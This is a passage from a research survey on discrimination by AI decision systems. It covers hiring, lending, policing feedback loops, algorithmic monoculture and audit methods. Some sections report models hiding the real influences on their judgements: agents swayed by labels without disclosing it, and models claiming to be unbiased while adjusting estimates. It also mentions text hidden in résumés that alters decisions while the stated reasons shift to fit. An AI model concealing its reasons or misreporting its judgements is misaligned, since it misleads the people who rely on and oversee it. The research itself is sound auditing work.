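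An agent may also treat people unequally while acting for them. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 play people of different races, gender identities and political views and choose between two reasonable actions in everyday situations. The choices differed between groups in 506 situations. When the choice was between a formal channel, such as an online booking system, and an informal one, such as a text message, the Native American and Pacific Islander characters chose the formal one 39.9% of the time, compared with 57.4% for white, Black and Asian characters. An agent that made the same assumption about a real user might text a plumber instead of asking for a written estimate, leaving the user with less evidence in a later dispute.

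Because the researchers were looking for differences and rewrote scenarios that showed none, the 506 cases do not show how common the problem is. The pattern did appear in models from more than one developer. When the researchers repeated 306 of the cases with Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-Max, the groups came out in the same order more than nine times in ten. These are among the newest models anyone has audited in this way, but stronger models existed by the end of 2026, and it is still unknown how the strongest ones treat people in such tests.

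### A preference for text written by AI

Most applications may soon be affected by whether a person or a language model wrote them, but audits that change a name or a dialect do not test for this. Laurito and colleagues (2025) had language models choose between two consumer products, scientific papers or films, one described by a person and the other by a model. The models chose the item with the AI-written description more often than human judges did.

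One objection is that the AI-written descriptions may simply have been better. The human judges were meant to account for this, but there were few of them, and people's preferences are an imperfect guide to quality. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025), which tested something closer to an employment decision, found that models preferred résumés they had written to equivalent ones written by people, even after the researchers controlled for content quality. The preference was stronger in larger models, perhaps because they are better at recognising their own style. Bui and colleagues gave the same explanation for their dialect findings.

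Whether the preference counts as discrimination is debatable, since people who write their own résumés are not a protected group. But it could have a disparate impact if, for example, older applicants were less likely to use AI. Applicants can avoid it by having a model rewrite their application, which makes it easier to avoid than racial bias. A speaker of African American English who did this would probably avoid the dialect penalty too, but only by hiding how she writes. If models favour their own style in particular, the best writing tool would depend on which model the employer uses, which applicants rarely know.

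### The value of lives in different countries

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues tested how models weigh the interests of people in different countries, which résumé audits don't measure. They asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving different numbers of people in two countries, and calculated an exchange rate from many choices. If a model is equally likely to choose 10 lives in one country or 15 in another, it values each life in the first country 1.5 times as highly. By this measure, GPT-4o valued lives in the United States well below lives in China, and lives in China below lives in Pakistan. They argued that such values become more coherent as models grow larger, which would mean the problem depends on capability as well as training.

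*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) objects that the questions forced the model to prefer one group. GPT-4o's answers ranked countries when it compared lives on a four-point scale with no neutral option, but it consistently valued the lives equally when the scale included a neutral midpoint. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that a model's ranking of countries changed with the context of use, so a single exchange rate may not describe the model in general.

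The rankings still have some meaning despite these objections. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated this kind of test with seven newer models, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2. A ranking fitted to some of a model's choices between countries correctly predicted 93% of its other choices on average, which would be very unlikely if the model had answered at random. But the outcomes that the models ranked highly did not work as incentives in the study's behavioural experiments.

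None of these experiments involved a decision about a real person, and a model that can answer "equal" may treat people equally in most situations. But some decisions don't allow that answer. If an aid agency asked a language model to choose who gets the last place on a flight, the model could choose based on a nationality preference that it doesn't show when a neutral answer is available. The agency could avoid this by telling the model to treat nationality as irrelevant and then checking its choices, or by drawing lots.

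## Whether biased decisions compound and spread

The audits of successive models each tested a single round of decisions. A small gap could still do great harm if each model's decisions made its successor more biased, or if many institutions made the same mistakes about the same people. Most of the evidence on whether bias grows over time comes from theorems and simulations, but the evidence on whether it spreads across institutions also includes records from deployed systems.

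### The compound-interest formula

Bohdal and colleagues offer a formula for how bias could grow. They describe the "fairness risk" at time *t* after the first AI systems come into use as

risk ~ βᵗ

where β is the rate at which models amplify bias. If β is 1, each model passes on the bias in its data unchanged. Bohdal and colleagues call this a "toy model" of bias that compounds like interest, and think β is typically above 1.

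The formula does not define how to measure the risk, but one can test it on a gap between two groups. Suppose a bank's approval rates differ by 2 percentage points, β is 1.1, and each unit of time is one round of retraining. The gap grows to 2.2 points after one round and about 5 after ten. After 50 rounds it would be about 235 points, but two approval rates cannot differ by more than 100, so the formula can describe at most the early rounds.

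It also assumes that each model learns only from the decisions of the one before. Training data usually includes other material, such as older records or outcomes that no model influenced. Suppose that 30% of each round's data keeps the original 2-point gap, while the other 70% comes from the latest model's decisions, which are a tenth more unequal than the data behind them. The gap in the data then follows this rule:

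new gap = 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 1.1 × old gap

The gap stops growing at 0.6 ÷ 0.23, or about 2.6 points. The table repeats this invented example with other shares of original data.

| Share of data that keeps the original gap | Gap after 10 rounds | Gap after 50 rounds | Where the gap settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.2 | 235 (impossible) | Nowhere |
| 5% | 4.3 | 36 | Nowhere |
| 10% | 3.7 | 9.1 | 20 |
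| 30% | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |

The gap settles if β multiplied by the share of data that comes from models is less than 1. If β is 1.1, slightly more than 9% of the data has to keep the original gap. A lender that retrains on both old and new records could easily meet this condition, but one that discards its old records might not.

### When a model exaggerates its data

A model can be more biased than its data even if its training works as intended. Suppose managers interviewed 60% of men and 40% of women with otherwise identical records. A model that has to predict "interview" or "reject" for each person will make the fewest mistakes by choosing "interview" for every man and "reject" for every woman. This turns a 20-point gap into a 100-point gap. Picking 60% of the men and 40% of the women at random would keep the gap at 20 points but lead to more mistakes.

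In *Directional Bias Amplification*, Wang and Russakovsky (2021) proposed a score for how much a model amplifies the bias in its data. The score is zero when the model's predictions are exactly as biased as the data, positive when they are more biased, and negative when they are less. A score of zero does not mean that the model is fair. Wang and Russakovsky also recommend reporting a range of uncertainty, because two training runs of the same model can differ in fairness.

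In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, one of the two studies that Bohdal and colleagues cite for a β above 1, Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) used this score in controlled experiments. They trained programs to sort small pictures into two classes. To create two artificial groups, they inverted some of the pictures, as in a photographic negative. For example, they might invert 30% of the pictures in one class and 70% in the other, which made inversion a clue to the class even though it had no real connection to it.

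The programs added no bias when the data had none, and consistently amplified it when the data was partly biased. When inversion matched class perfectly, the bias could not grow, and on the harder set of pictures the programs reduced it because they sometimes failed to recognise an inverted picture. So β varied even in this simple task, and could fall below 1.

Bias amplification also varied with the size of the program, and was lowest in medium-sized ones. Hall and colleagues suggest that small programs relied on inversion because it was easy to detect, while large ones could learn both the real differences between the classes and the misleading clue, and used the clue to become more confident. Accuracy kept rising with size, so the most accurate program was not the one that amplified bias least.

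The difficulty of the task mattered too. Early in training, the programs amplified bias heavily when the group was easier to recognise than the class, and reduced it when the class was easier. Hiring probably resembles the first situation, since a person's sex is often obvious from their name, while a CV is a poor guide to how well they will work.

Some amplification is easy to remove. Leino, Black and colleagues found in *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (2018) that a common training method gives too much weight to weakly informative details when there is little data. Removing selected details consistently reduced the bias without harming accuracy. Hall and colleagues likewise found less amplification with very large training sets, but also with very small ones. These experiments covered one round of training, so they can help estimate β but cannot show that bias compounds.

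### Police records that confirm themselves

Predictive policing software uses past crime records to decide where to send patrols. Officers find crimes only where they go, and the software then learns from what they find. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) proves that this loop can turn a small difference between neighbourhoods into an extreme one.

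Their model has one officer and two neighbourhoods. An urn holds a red ball for each recorded crime in neighbourhood A and a black ball for each one in neighbourhood B. Every morning someone draws a ball, sends the officer to the matching neighbourhood and returns the ball to the urn. If the officer finds a crime, the urn gets another ball of the same colour, which makes a return visit more likely.

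Even if both neighbourhoods have the same crime rate, the software does not tend towards an equal split of patrols. Each one's share settles at a level that depends on chance and on the initial records. With nine old records from A and one from B, A would receive 90% of the patrols on average, so the old imbalance would tend to persist without growing.

If a visit to A has a 10% chance of finding a crime and a visit to B an 11% chance, the software eventually sends every patrol to B. This is close to what Bohdal and colleagues had in mind, because the records grow like two savings accounts with slightly different interest rates. But the process can be very slow. When A's records have grown a thousandfold, B's will have grown about two-thousandfold. If the neighbourhoods started with equal records, B would still receive only two-thirds of the patrols.

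Ensign and colleagues also simulated two areas of Oakland, California, using police records and estimates of drug use. If patrols had matched drug use, 56.7% would have gone to the area with more recorded incidents. Over 1,000 simulated days, the urn model moved towards sending all patrols there. Including crimes reported by residents reduced the error but did not remove it. They then simulated PredPol, a commercial program that Los Angeles and other cities were using. Its predictions varied widely from run to run and did not settle at the right level.

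The remedy was to discard some of the records. If patrols go to one area 90% of the time, the police should discard the records of 90% of the crimes they discover there and 10% of those they discover in the other area. This worked in the simulations without any change to PredPol's own code. Ensign and colleagues warn that it might fail if residents and officers don't record crime equally well everywhere.

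Reweighting would not help the bank in the loan example, because the bank has no repayment records for the people it refused. To get those records, it would have to lend to a random sample of the applicants it would otherwise refuse and accept some defaults.

### Decisions that change people, and models that train on models

A decision can also change the people it concerns. Lydia Liu and colleagues (2018) modeled a lender whose customers' credit scores rise when they repay and fall when they default. Suppose repaying a loan adds 75 points and defaulting takes away 150. In the loan example, the bank could raise group B's approval rate to 80%, equal to group A's, by lending to 40 more people who each have a 40% chance of repaying. Their credit scores would fall by 60 points on average (0.4 × 75 − 0.6 × 150 = −60).

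In Liu's model, a rule that equalises approvals can harm the group it favours, although it can help if more of those borrowers are likely to repay. The model covers only one round of lending, so it does not show that the harm compounds.

Rohan Taori and Tatsunori Hashimoto (2022) found that when a model's output becomes training data for its successors, whether bias stays under control depends on how closely the output resembles a random sample of the original data. The model that interviews 60% of men and 40% of women meets this condition, but the one that interviews every man and no women does not. In their experiments on images and text, models that behaved more like random samplers were more stable. β alone does not capture this condition, because two equally accurate models can affect later data quite differently.

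Sierra Wyllie, Ilia Shumailov and Nicolas Papernot (2024) simulated many generations of models trained on earlier models' output. Later generations could become less accurate, less fair and less representative of minorities, even when the original data was unbiased. They also found that choosing more representative training examples in each round could counteract this.

None of these studies followed a deployed system through many rounds of retraining. The résumé audit by Gao and colleagues is closer to a real test, because developers train language models partly on web text, some of which earlier models wrote. GPT-3.5-turbo's preference for white names did not compound in later models. Developers had worked to remove that bias, so the result shows that they can overcome the feedback loop for a bias they are looking for, not that the loop is harmless. They have paid less attention to dialect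 bias, which could more easily grow unnoticed.

### Ten employers and one model

Suppose ten employers each have a 20% chance of rejecting a good candidate. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject her is 0.2 to the tenth power, or about one in ten million. If they all use the same model and it gives the same answer each time, the chance is 20%.

If 1,000 good candidates each apply to all ten employers, they can expect about 2,000 wrongful rejections in total, whether the employers screen independently or share a model. Independent screening spreads these rejections widely, so almost everyone passes the first stage with at least one employer. With a shared model, all ten employers reject the same 200 or so people.

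A shared model can turn a moderate gap between groups into a much more serious one. If ten employers each wrongly reject 15% of good candidates from group A and 25% from group B, and their mistakes are independent, almost nobody in either group is rejected by all ten. With a shared model, every employer rejects the same 15% of good candidates from group A and the same 25% from group B. The gap at each employer is still 10 points, but the gap in complete exclusion rises from almost nothing to 10 points.

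Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, describe the case of Kyle Behm, whom one employer after another rejected. He eventually learned that they all used the same hiring algorithm, which had apparently marked him down because of a mental health condition. Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman (2022) object to such exclusion even when its victims have no protected characteristic in common. On that view, monoculture can wrong people without discriminating against them in the legal sense.

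Employers may still have good reasons to share a model. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan (2021) analysed two firms that choose between their own algorithms and a more accurate shared one. They found cases in which each firm does better with the shared algorithm whatever the other does, but when both use it, they hire worse candidates on average than if both had used their own, because two independent assessments contain more information than one. A monoculture can therefore develop without any firm wanting it, although in this analysis the harm falls on the firms, and protected groups are not considered.

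### Records from a hiring vendor

The best evidence from a deployed system comes from pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants by having them play online games. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, 2026) obtained its records of about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. The games measured traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees from random people in its database. On average, the models recommended 58% of the applicants for a position. Employers probably rejected most of the others without a person looking at their applications.

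Most of these models differed, but twelve of the games were the same for every job, and pymetrics reused an applicant's results for 330 days. Among people who applied for ten positions, the models rejected 4% from all ten. If the ten decisions had been independent, with each model rejecting applicants at the average rate, fewer than one applicant in a thousand would have been rejected from all ten.

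Bommasani and colleagues compared this with an experiment in which Kline and colleagues sent 83,000 fictitious applications to large American employers. The share of applicants whom every employer ignored was about what would be expected if the employers had decided independently. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the extra repeated rejections at pymetrics may be specific to screening through one vendor.

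The comparison is weaker than it looks because Kline and colleagues designed their fictitious applicants to be equally appealing, whereas real applicants differ in ability. Even employers that decide independently would tend to reject the same weak applicants. Bommasani and colleagues had no separate measure of ability, so they cannot tell how many of the repeated rejections were mistakes.

For one study, pymetrics ran 939 applicants through 495 models, and each applicant was acceptable to at least 52 of them. But applicants do not know which jobs use the models that would accept them. In a more realistic simulation, people had to apply for 25 positions before the share rejected everywhere fell below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

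The records also showed racial gaps that varied by job. American regulators look for cases where a group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate and the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, well within that limit. But about 11% of individual positions failed the test for Black applicants, and those positions received 26% of Black applicants' applications. These figures are incomplete because only about 40% of applicants had stated their race, but they show that one vendor's models can spread discrimination unevenly, even though pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model.

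Competing AI systems may keep failing on the same cases even as each one improves. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) found that competing commercial systems for images, speech and text often failed on the same cases. Better versions did little to change this, because the improvements mostly helped with cases that another system already handled correctly.

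### Different models with similar mistakes

Choosing a different language model from its competitors may not protect an employer from these problems, because different models can make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of more than 350 models to multiple-choice questions. In one set of 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Random guessing among the three wrong answers would have produced a match 33% of the time.

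Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reached the same conclusion about accuracy with 130 models. The study grouped models of similar ability and compared only those from different developers, which makes it less likely that one had learned from another.

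Part of this similarity may be harmless. Strong models answer the easy questions correctly, and the wrong answers they still give may be the most plausible ones. Both studies also used models that are now well over a year old. But their results suggest that a market with many advanced models would not automatically produce independent decisions.

Kim and colleagues then simulated hiring with 20 language models and real résumés. Each employer interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 employers had chosen at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview. If they had all used one model, 75% would have received none. When each employer used a different model, about 20% received none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, but using different models still gave applicants far fewer than 20 independent chances.

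AI systems may also influence one another directly. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, used an invented welfare scenario to describe "implicit social scoring", a risk that arises from interactions among AI agents rather than from any single agent. The scenario gives a reason to look for the problem but no evidence of how likely it is.

### Whether a shared model excludes more people

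Hedden and Raghavan doubt that monoculture leaves more people without work. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten remain jobless whether the firms share one algorithm or each use a different one. Under a shared algorithm, the first firm hires the top candidate and the next hires the runner-up, so rejection by one firm does not mean rejection by all. The example of the ten employers doesn't account for this, because in it each employer keeps rejecting the same people no matter how many places it has left.

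Kim and colleagues found something similar when they simulated 60 applicants competing for 30 jobs. Half the applicants had to miss out, whichever models the employers used. When employers shared a single model, the applicants who found work got jobs they liked better, because they could choose between several offers. Under the shared model, applying for all 30 jobs instead of one roughly doubled an applicant's chances, compared with a sevenfold increase when employers chose at random. A shared model could therefore help people who don't have the time or money to send out dozens of applications.

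Even when the number of jobs is fixed, the choice of hiring algorithms can affect which groups get them. Hedden and Raghavan point out that if all firms used a single algorithm with an extreme bias, it would shut out a whole group, while firms with different biases might each hire people whom the others reject. But a shared algorithm without extreme bias could protect a group that many slightly different algorithms happened to leave out. They conclude that neither shared nor varied algorithms are clearly safer.

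Real employers show both independent and shared bias. Some of the companies that Kline and colleagues tested favoured men and others favoured women, so an applicant who lost out at one company could benefit at another. If all of them adopted one company's preferences, that balance would disappear. Racial discrimination mostly ran in the same direction, so Black applicants already faced correlated decisions. Hedden and Raghavan note that hiring managers also tend to underestimate people with foreign accents. These applicants could fare better under a shared model with a smaller bias.

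The argument from a fixed number of places is less useful outside hiring and college admissions. A court has no quota of defendants to release, and a welfare agency doesn't have to approve a set number of claims. If many agencies used the same faulty fraud score, none would have to accept the people the others had flagged. Hedden and Raghavan leave medicine and criminal justice to later research. They think lending resembles hiring because lenders have a fixed amount of money to lend, but a lender can also put that money elsewhere.

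Hedden and Raghavan take more seriously the objection that a monoculture yields less information about the people it overlooks. If a few recruiters scroll past someone's profile, a hiring platform may count this against the person and stop showing the profile to anyone. The researchers proved that, in a simple model where everyone chooses what currently looks best, people who share a single pool of information are eventually more likely to miss the best option than people divided among several separate pools.

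Compounding and spread can reinforce each other. If every bank relied on one lending model, none would lend to the good borrowers the model underestimates, so no bank would have records showing the mistake. With different models, some banks would lend to those people and discover that they repay. A shared system could make up for this by deliberately trying uncertain cases, as most large online platforms already do to some extent. Hedden and Raghavan cite a study of hiring data from a large American company in which an algorithm that gave a chance to candidates it was uncertain about selected a more diverse group than algorithms that always chose the candidates who looked best.

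### Correcting one model for everyone

Hedden and Raghavan add that a monoculture might make discrimination easier to find and remove, because the outcomes depend on a single ranking. Suppose ten employers use models with the same fault, and an auditor can repair one model a year. If the employers share one model, the fault affects all ten for one year, which is ten employer-years of biased decisions. If each employer has its own model, the fault affects one employer for one year, another for two, and so on up to ten, which adds up to 55 employer-years.

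Bias in a shared system can be corrected on a large scale. The manufacturer of the health-care algorithm, for example, could correct the target for every hospital that used it. Shared systems can also make discrimination easier to study. Bommasani and colleagues obtained the decisions of 156 employers from one company, while Kline and colleagues had to invent tens of thousands of applicants.

But the benefit depends on someone finding the fault, which took years with the health-care algorithm. The researchers at pymetrics missed the gaps in individual jobs because they had analyzed all the positions together. A bad correction would also reach everyone at once. If Amsterdam's Smart Check had been a national system, its failed correction could have affected applicants across the country.

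Language models from different developers may combine the drawbacks of a shared model and of separate ones. If they make similar mistakes, they can exclude the same people, as a shared model would. But each developer has to find and fix the fault separately, so an applicant whom one corrected model treats fairly may still face the same error at an employer that uses another model.

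## Whether testing can find discrimination

Correcting a shared model can help everyone it evaluates, but someone has to find the fault first. That is hard with a language model, because it accepts any text and nobody can list everything that might affect its answer. Auditors mainly use four methods: submitting paired cases, comparing the success rates of real applicants, reading the model's stated reasons, and examining its internal workings.

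### How many pairs an audit needs

Suppose an auditor submits *N* applications twice, once with a white name and once with a Black name. Only the pairs that get different answers affect the result. If *W* pairs favour the white applicant and *B* pairs favour the Black applicant, the gap is

(*W* − *B*) / *N*

and chance alone can easily produce a gap, in either direction, of up to about

2 × √(*W* + *B*) / *N*

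When Gao and colleagues tested GPT-5.4-mini on 24,024 pairs, the model favoured the white applicant in 871 and the Black applicant in 904. The gap was 0.14 percentage points, well within the chance margin of 0.35. An employer that tested the same model with 500 pairs could expect it to treat the two applicants differently in about 37 of them. The margin would then be about 2.4 points, so the employer could easily miss a gap as large as the 2.1 points that Kline and colleagues found among large American employers. The formula also assumes that the pairs are independent, so an audit that reuses a few résumés under many names has a wider margin than the formula gives.

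### Changing the form of the question

Martin Lukk found that language models distributing charitable aid favoured minority applicants when they rated appeals one at a time, but penalised some of them when they ranked appeals side by side. If the same happened elsewhere, an auditor could find bias for or against minority applicants depending on which method they chose. Vohra and Ravikiran looked for this reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage in *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026). They sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. For each field, they varied the names on 12 invented profiles. The models rated an applicant from 1 to 5, gave a yes or no, or ranked four applicants.

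The reversal did not appear. None of the 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. In hiring, the models shortlisted Black applicants 0.2 points less often than white applicants, a gap that could be due to chance. The test would probably have detected a gap of 0.5 points. The test of rankings was less sensitive. To check it, Vohra and Ravikiran planted biases of known size in the triage results. They recovered most of the two larger biases (0.48 of 0.50 and 0.19 of 0.25) but could not distinguish the two smaller ones, 0.05 and 0.10, from no bias.

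Being listed first moved an applicant up 0.11 of a place in a list of four, about twice the largest effect of a name. The article's title overstates these findings, because the difference between the two effects could be due to chance, and rewording the instructions made no detectable difference. Rewording had at first seemed to lower the ratings of Black applicants by 0.32 points, but the researchers then noticed that the Black names in that test happened to be on weaker applications. When they compared the same applications, the effect shrank to 0.01 points. A mistake in an audit's design can therefore create a gap.

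The auditor also has to measure the answer that the institution will act on. Some new decision models give a probability for each option, and the customer's software takes the most likely one. Havinga (2026), in *When the Top Answer Decides*, asked such models who had written a child's phrase with no hint of gender. One model gave "girl" an average probability of 59% against "boy", but chose "girl" in 89% of the answers that named either. An audit of the probabilities would have made this preference look mild. In yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to grant a loan or a visa, changing the person described from a man to a woman altered between 1% and 3.5% of the answers in six models. One of the six, a commercial model called Jev, also changed 1.4% of its answers when Havinga repeated identical requests, so a single changed answer is poor evidence of bias.

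### Whether the model can judge applicants at all

Equal treatment in a paired audit is reassuring only if the model also responds to things that should matter, because a screener that accepts everyone has no gap between groups either. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested this in *Can AI Judge You?* with 210 invented résumés for 14 jobs in India, such as software engineer and orthopaedic surgeon. They started with résumés that met every requirement, then removed up to three required qualifications or added up to three desirable ones. Four open-weight models judged each résumé 20 times. The table shows the number of jobs in which a model's average judgement fell when the résumé lacked three required qualifications.

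| Model | Yes-or-no decision | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 5 of 14 | 13 of 14 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 12 of 14 | 14 of 14 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 2 of 14 | 14 of 14 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 11 of 14 | 14 of 14 |

The models usually scored applicants lower for the missing qualifications, but often did not change their decisions. For one engineering job, MiniMax-M3's average score fell from 72 to 59.5, yet it still shortlisted the weaker applicant every time. When the researchers asked about each qualification separately, MiniMax-M3 identified only 26% of the missing requirements, compared with 87% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

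Comparing applicants caused a different problem, because the order of the résumés affected the models' choices. All four models chose the stronger of two résumés more often when it came second, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Nemotron-3-Ultra chose it less than half the time when it came first. Vohra and Ravikiran had found an advantage for the first applicant instead, so an employer cannot apply one standard correction for order. An employer could submit each pair in both orders, but a list of 50 applicants has far too many possible orders to try.

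Roy and colleagues also added names to the résumés. Surnames associated with India's constitutionally protected Scheduled Castes and Tribes made no significant difference to the scores. With names associated with American ethnic groups, three models showed no significant differences, but Nemotron-3-Ultra showed 29. For example, it gave the same surgeon's résumé a median score of 78 with Hispanic men's names and 85 with South Asian women's names. An audit of its yes-or-no answers could easily miss this, because those answers barely changed even when qualifications were missing.

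The same models showed clear stereotypes about who does these jobs. When asked to invent names for people who do them, they chose Scheduled Caste or Tribe surnames 8% to 11% of the time, although these groups make up about 29% of India's population. Yet such surnames did not lower the average score of a real application. A test for stereotypes can therefore be a poor predictor of a model's decisions.

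Experts who compared pairs of the test's résumés agreed with the intended order in about 80% of their judgements, so some of the "weaker" applicants may not have been weaker. The study also has no data on job performance. A model could respond to every listed qualification and still choose poor employees if the employer had listed the wrong ones.

### Adding realistic detail

Most paired audits use short, plain requests, but an employer's instructions usually say much more, for example about the company and how selective to be. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) varied the names on real résumés from the information technology sector and told several models not to discriminate, using four versions of the instruction that ranged from a brief legal reminder to a detailed statement of fairness principles. With a plain request,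 the gaps were close to zero.

The researchers then added a description of Meta from its careers page. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash now recommended Black applicants for interview 6 to 9 points more often than identical white applicants. In Mistral Small, an open model, the gap grew from 2 points to 11. Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but it returned when the researchers also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Women gained a similar but generally smaller advantage over men.

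Karvonen and Marks tested whether the gap came from phrases praising diversity in Meta's description. When they deleted those phrases, the gap stayed about the same size. They could not predict which combination of details would produce a gap, and an employer probably could not either.

These models are old as of late 2026, and newer ones may do better. Vohra and Ravikiran found no clear gap in newer models, but they used minimal requests, so their result is weak evidence of how those models behave when given a page of company information. Testing every combination would also be expensive. With five signals of group membership, four forms of question, ten company descriptions and three levels of selectivity, an auditor would have 600 settings to test, which would take 6 million requests at 5,000 pairs of requests per setting. A developer might pay for this, but an employer would do better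 to test the one setting it plans to use.

### Comparing the success rates of real applicants

An employer can test for discrimination without artificial requests by comparing how often real applicants from different groups succeed. This method can reveal a penalty for dialect or for a particular college even if no auditor thought to test for it. However, the employer must know each applicant's group, and only about 40% of pymetrics applicants had stated their race.

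A difference in success rates also does not show what caused it. In the loan example, a lender with perfect predictions would approve 80% of group A and 60% of group B. Group B's rate is three-quarters of group A's, which would fail the four-fifths test that American regulators use in hiring. Conversely, if an employer's female applicants are better qualified on average, a model that penalises women could still select men and women at equal rates.

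Overall rates can hide gaps in individual jobs, as they did at pymetrics. They also leave out anyone who never applied, including people who didn't see the job because an agentic recruiter advertised it elsewhere.

### Reasons that leave out the cause

An auditor may not be able to detect a language model's bias by reading its explanations. Karvonen and Marks tested whether explanations revealed the bias they had measured. They searched for keywords and had GPT-4o read the explanations, but neither method found any mention of race or gender as a reason. They then looked at 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet had changed its decision when the name changed. Its step-by-step reasoning never acknowledged the applicant's race or gender in these cases either.

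Newer models can also conceal influences on their answers. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) had coding agents grade a file of answers that one model had written but that the file attributed to different models. The agents gave higher grades to answers labelled as the work of more capable models, and mostly did not say that the labels had affected their grading. The study did not test bias between groups of people, but the name of a university beside an applicant's test answers could have a similar effect. Qwen models were more open in a task where an estimate decided whether money went to a good cause. They often explained that they were aiming for the good outcome, while Claude models adjusted their estimates in the same way but claimed to be unbiased.

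A model's stated reasons are more useful when an auditor compares them across pairs of matching applications. *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison using real American mortgage applications from 2023 that lenders had refused. The study used 8,373 pairs, each with identical income, loan and debt figures. One version kept the applicant's own neighbourhood, where many residents were Black, Hispanic or Asian, and the other used a mostly white neighbourhood in the same metropolitan area with a similar average income. Four small open models approved or refused each version and chose from nine standard reasons for refusal.

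Three models refused the minority-neighbourhood version clearly more often. The largest gap was 20.6 points, for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B refused 54.7% of applications compared with 34.0% of the white-neighbourhood versions. Mistral-7B refused the two versions almost equally often, so an audit of its decisions alone would have found little wrong. But when it refused both versions, it gave more reasons for the minority version. For Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, it cited the catch-all reason "other" in 51.3% of these refusals, compared with 7.7% for the white version. Applicants who are told they owe too much can pay off some debt before applying again, but those given "other" as a reason don't learn what to change.

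An auditor can also check the reasons a model gives for a decision against the application. A version of Llama trained for finance cited credit history in 52.6% of refusals for Black neighbourhoods in Georgia and 45.9% of refusals for matching white neighbourhoods. The applications contained no information about credit history, so the model had no basis for citing it.

Agarwal and colleagues then tried instructions against bias. The table gives the average gap in refusal rates, in percentage points.

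| Model | No instruction | Told to ignore the neighbourhood | Told to act as a fair-lending examiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.0 | 5.6 | 14.1 |
| Llama-Open-Finance-8B | 8.8 | 8.2 | 9.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1 | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.6 | near 0 | 1.8 |

No instruction worked for every model. A milder reminder to obey fair-lending law raised Qwen's gap to 6.8 points. It also led three of the four models to use "other" more unequally, which made some of the unfairness harder to challenge.

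These figures probably overstate the problem in current lending software. The models were much smaller than those a lender would probably choose, and they were given no credit scores, which may have made them rely more on the neighbourhood. The researchers also sent the requests in a format that the general-purpose models were not trained to use, which could have weakened the instructions. The stronger result is that comparing reasons exposed a difference in Mistral-7B that comparing decisions had missed.

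Even if records of a model's reasons are usually accurate, they may not be when someone interferes with a decision. Roy and colleagues found that when an unauthorised request or text hidden in a résumé changed a decision, the model's account of the applicant's qualifications could change to fit. A reviewer might then think the decision was justified and miss the interference.

### Changing the model from the inside

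If a model's stated reasons are unreliable, an auditor with access to its parameters can look for the cause of a decision directly. A language model represents the text it processes as long lists of numbers. Karvonen and Marks averaged these lists over texts about white people and over texts about Black people, then subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a direction along which the model's representation of race varies. They found a direction for gender in the same way.

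They then removed the differences between applicants along each direction. If **v** is the model's list of numbers, **u** is the direction (scaled to length 1) and *b* is the midpoint between the two groups, the edited list is

**v**′ = **v** − (**v** · **u** − *b*) **u**

Suppose white applicants average 3 along the race direction and Black applicants average −1, so the midpoint is 1. An applicant who measures 2.6 has 1.6 subtracted, and one who measures −0.5 has 1.5 added, so both end up at 1. The rest of the list, which includes most of the model's information about their work, stays the same.

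In four open models, this reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test, and usually to below 1 point. It worked on real résumés even though the researchers had calculated the directions from a separate set of invented decisions. Most models lost little general ability. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 0.1 points in Mistral Small and by 3.7 points in the smaller of two Gemma-3 models.

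The edit also helped to identify why the models had favoured applicants who belonged to an alumni group at a historically Black college, such as Morehouse, over those from Georgetown or Emory. Removing the race direction greatly reduced the gap, which suggests that the models were using the college as a proxy for race. Comparing decisions could not have distinguished this from a preference based on the colleges' reputations.

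Editing has a short record, however. In earlier work by Nguyen and Tan, a similar method removed about half the bias and worked poorly when requests were worded differently. Karvonen and Marks tested only two racial groups and two genders. They did not test dialect, for which recent models have shown much larger penalties than for names. An employer that rents a closed model over the internet cannot edit it, although the developer could.

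### Models that recognise tests

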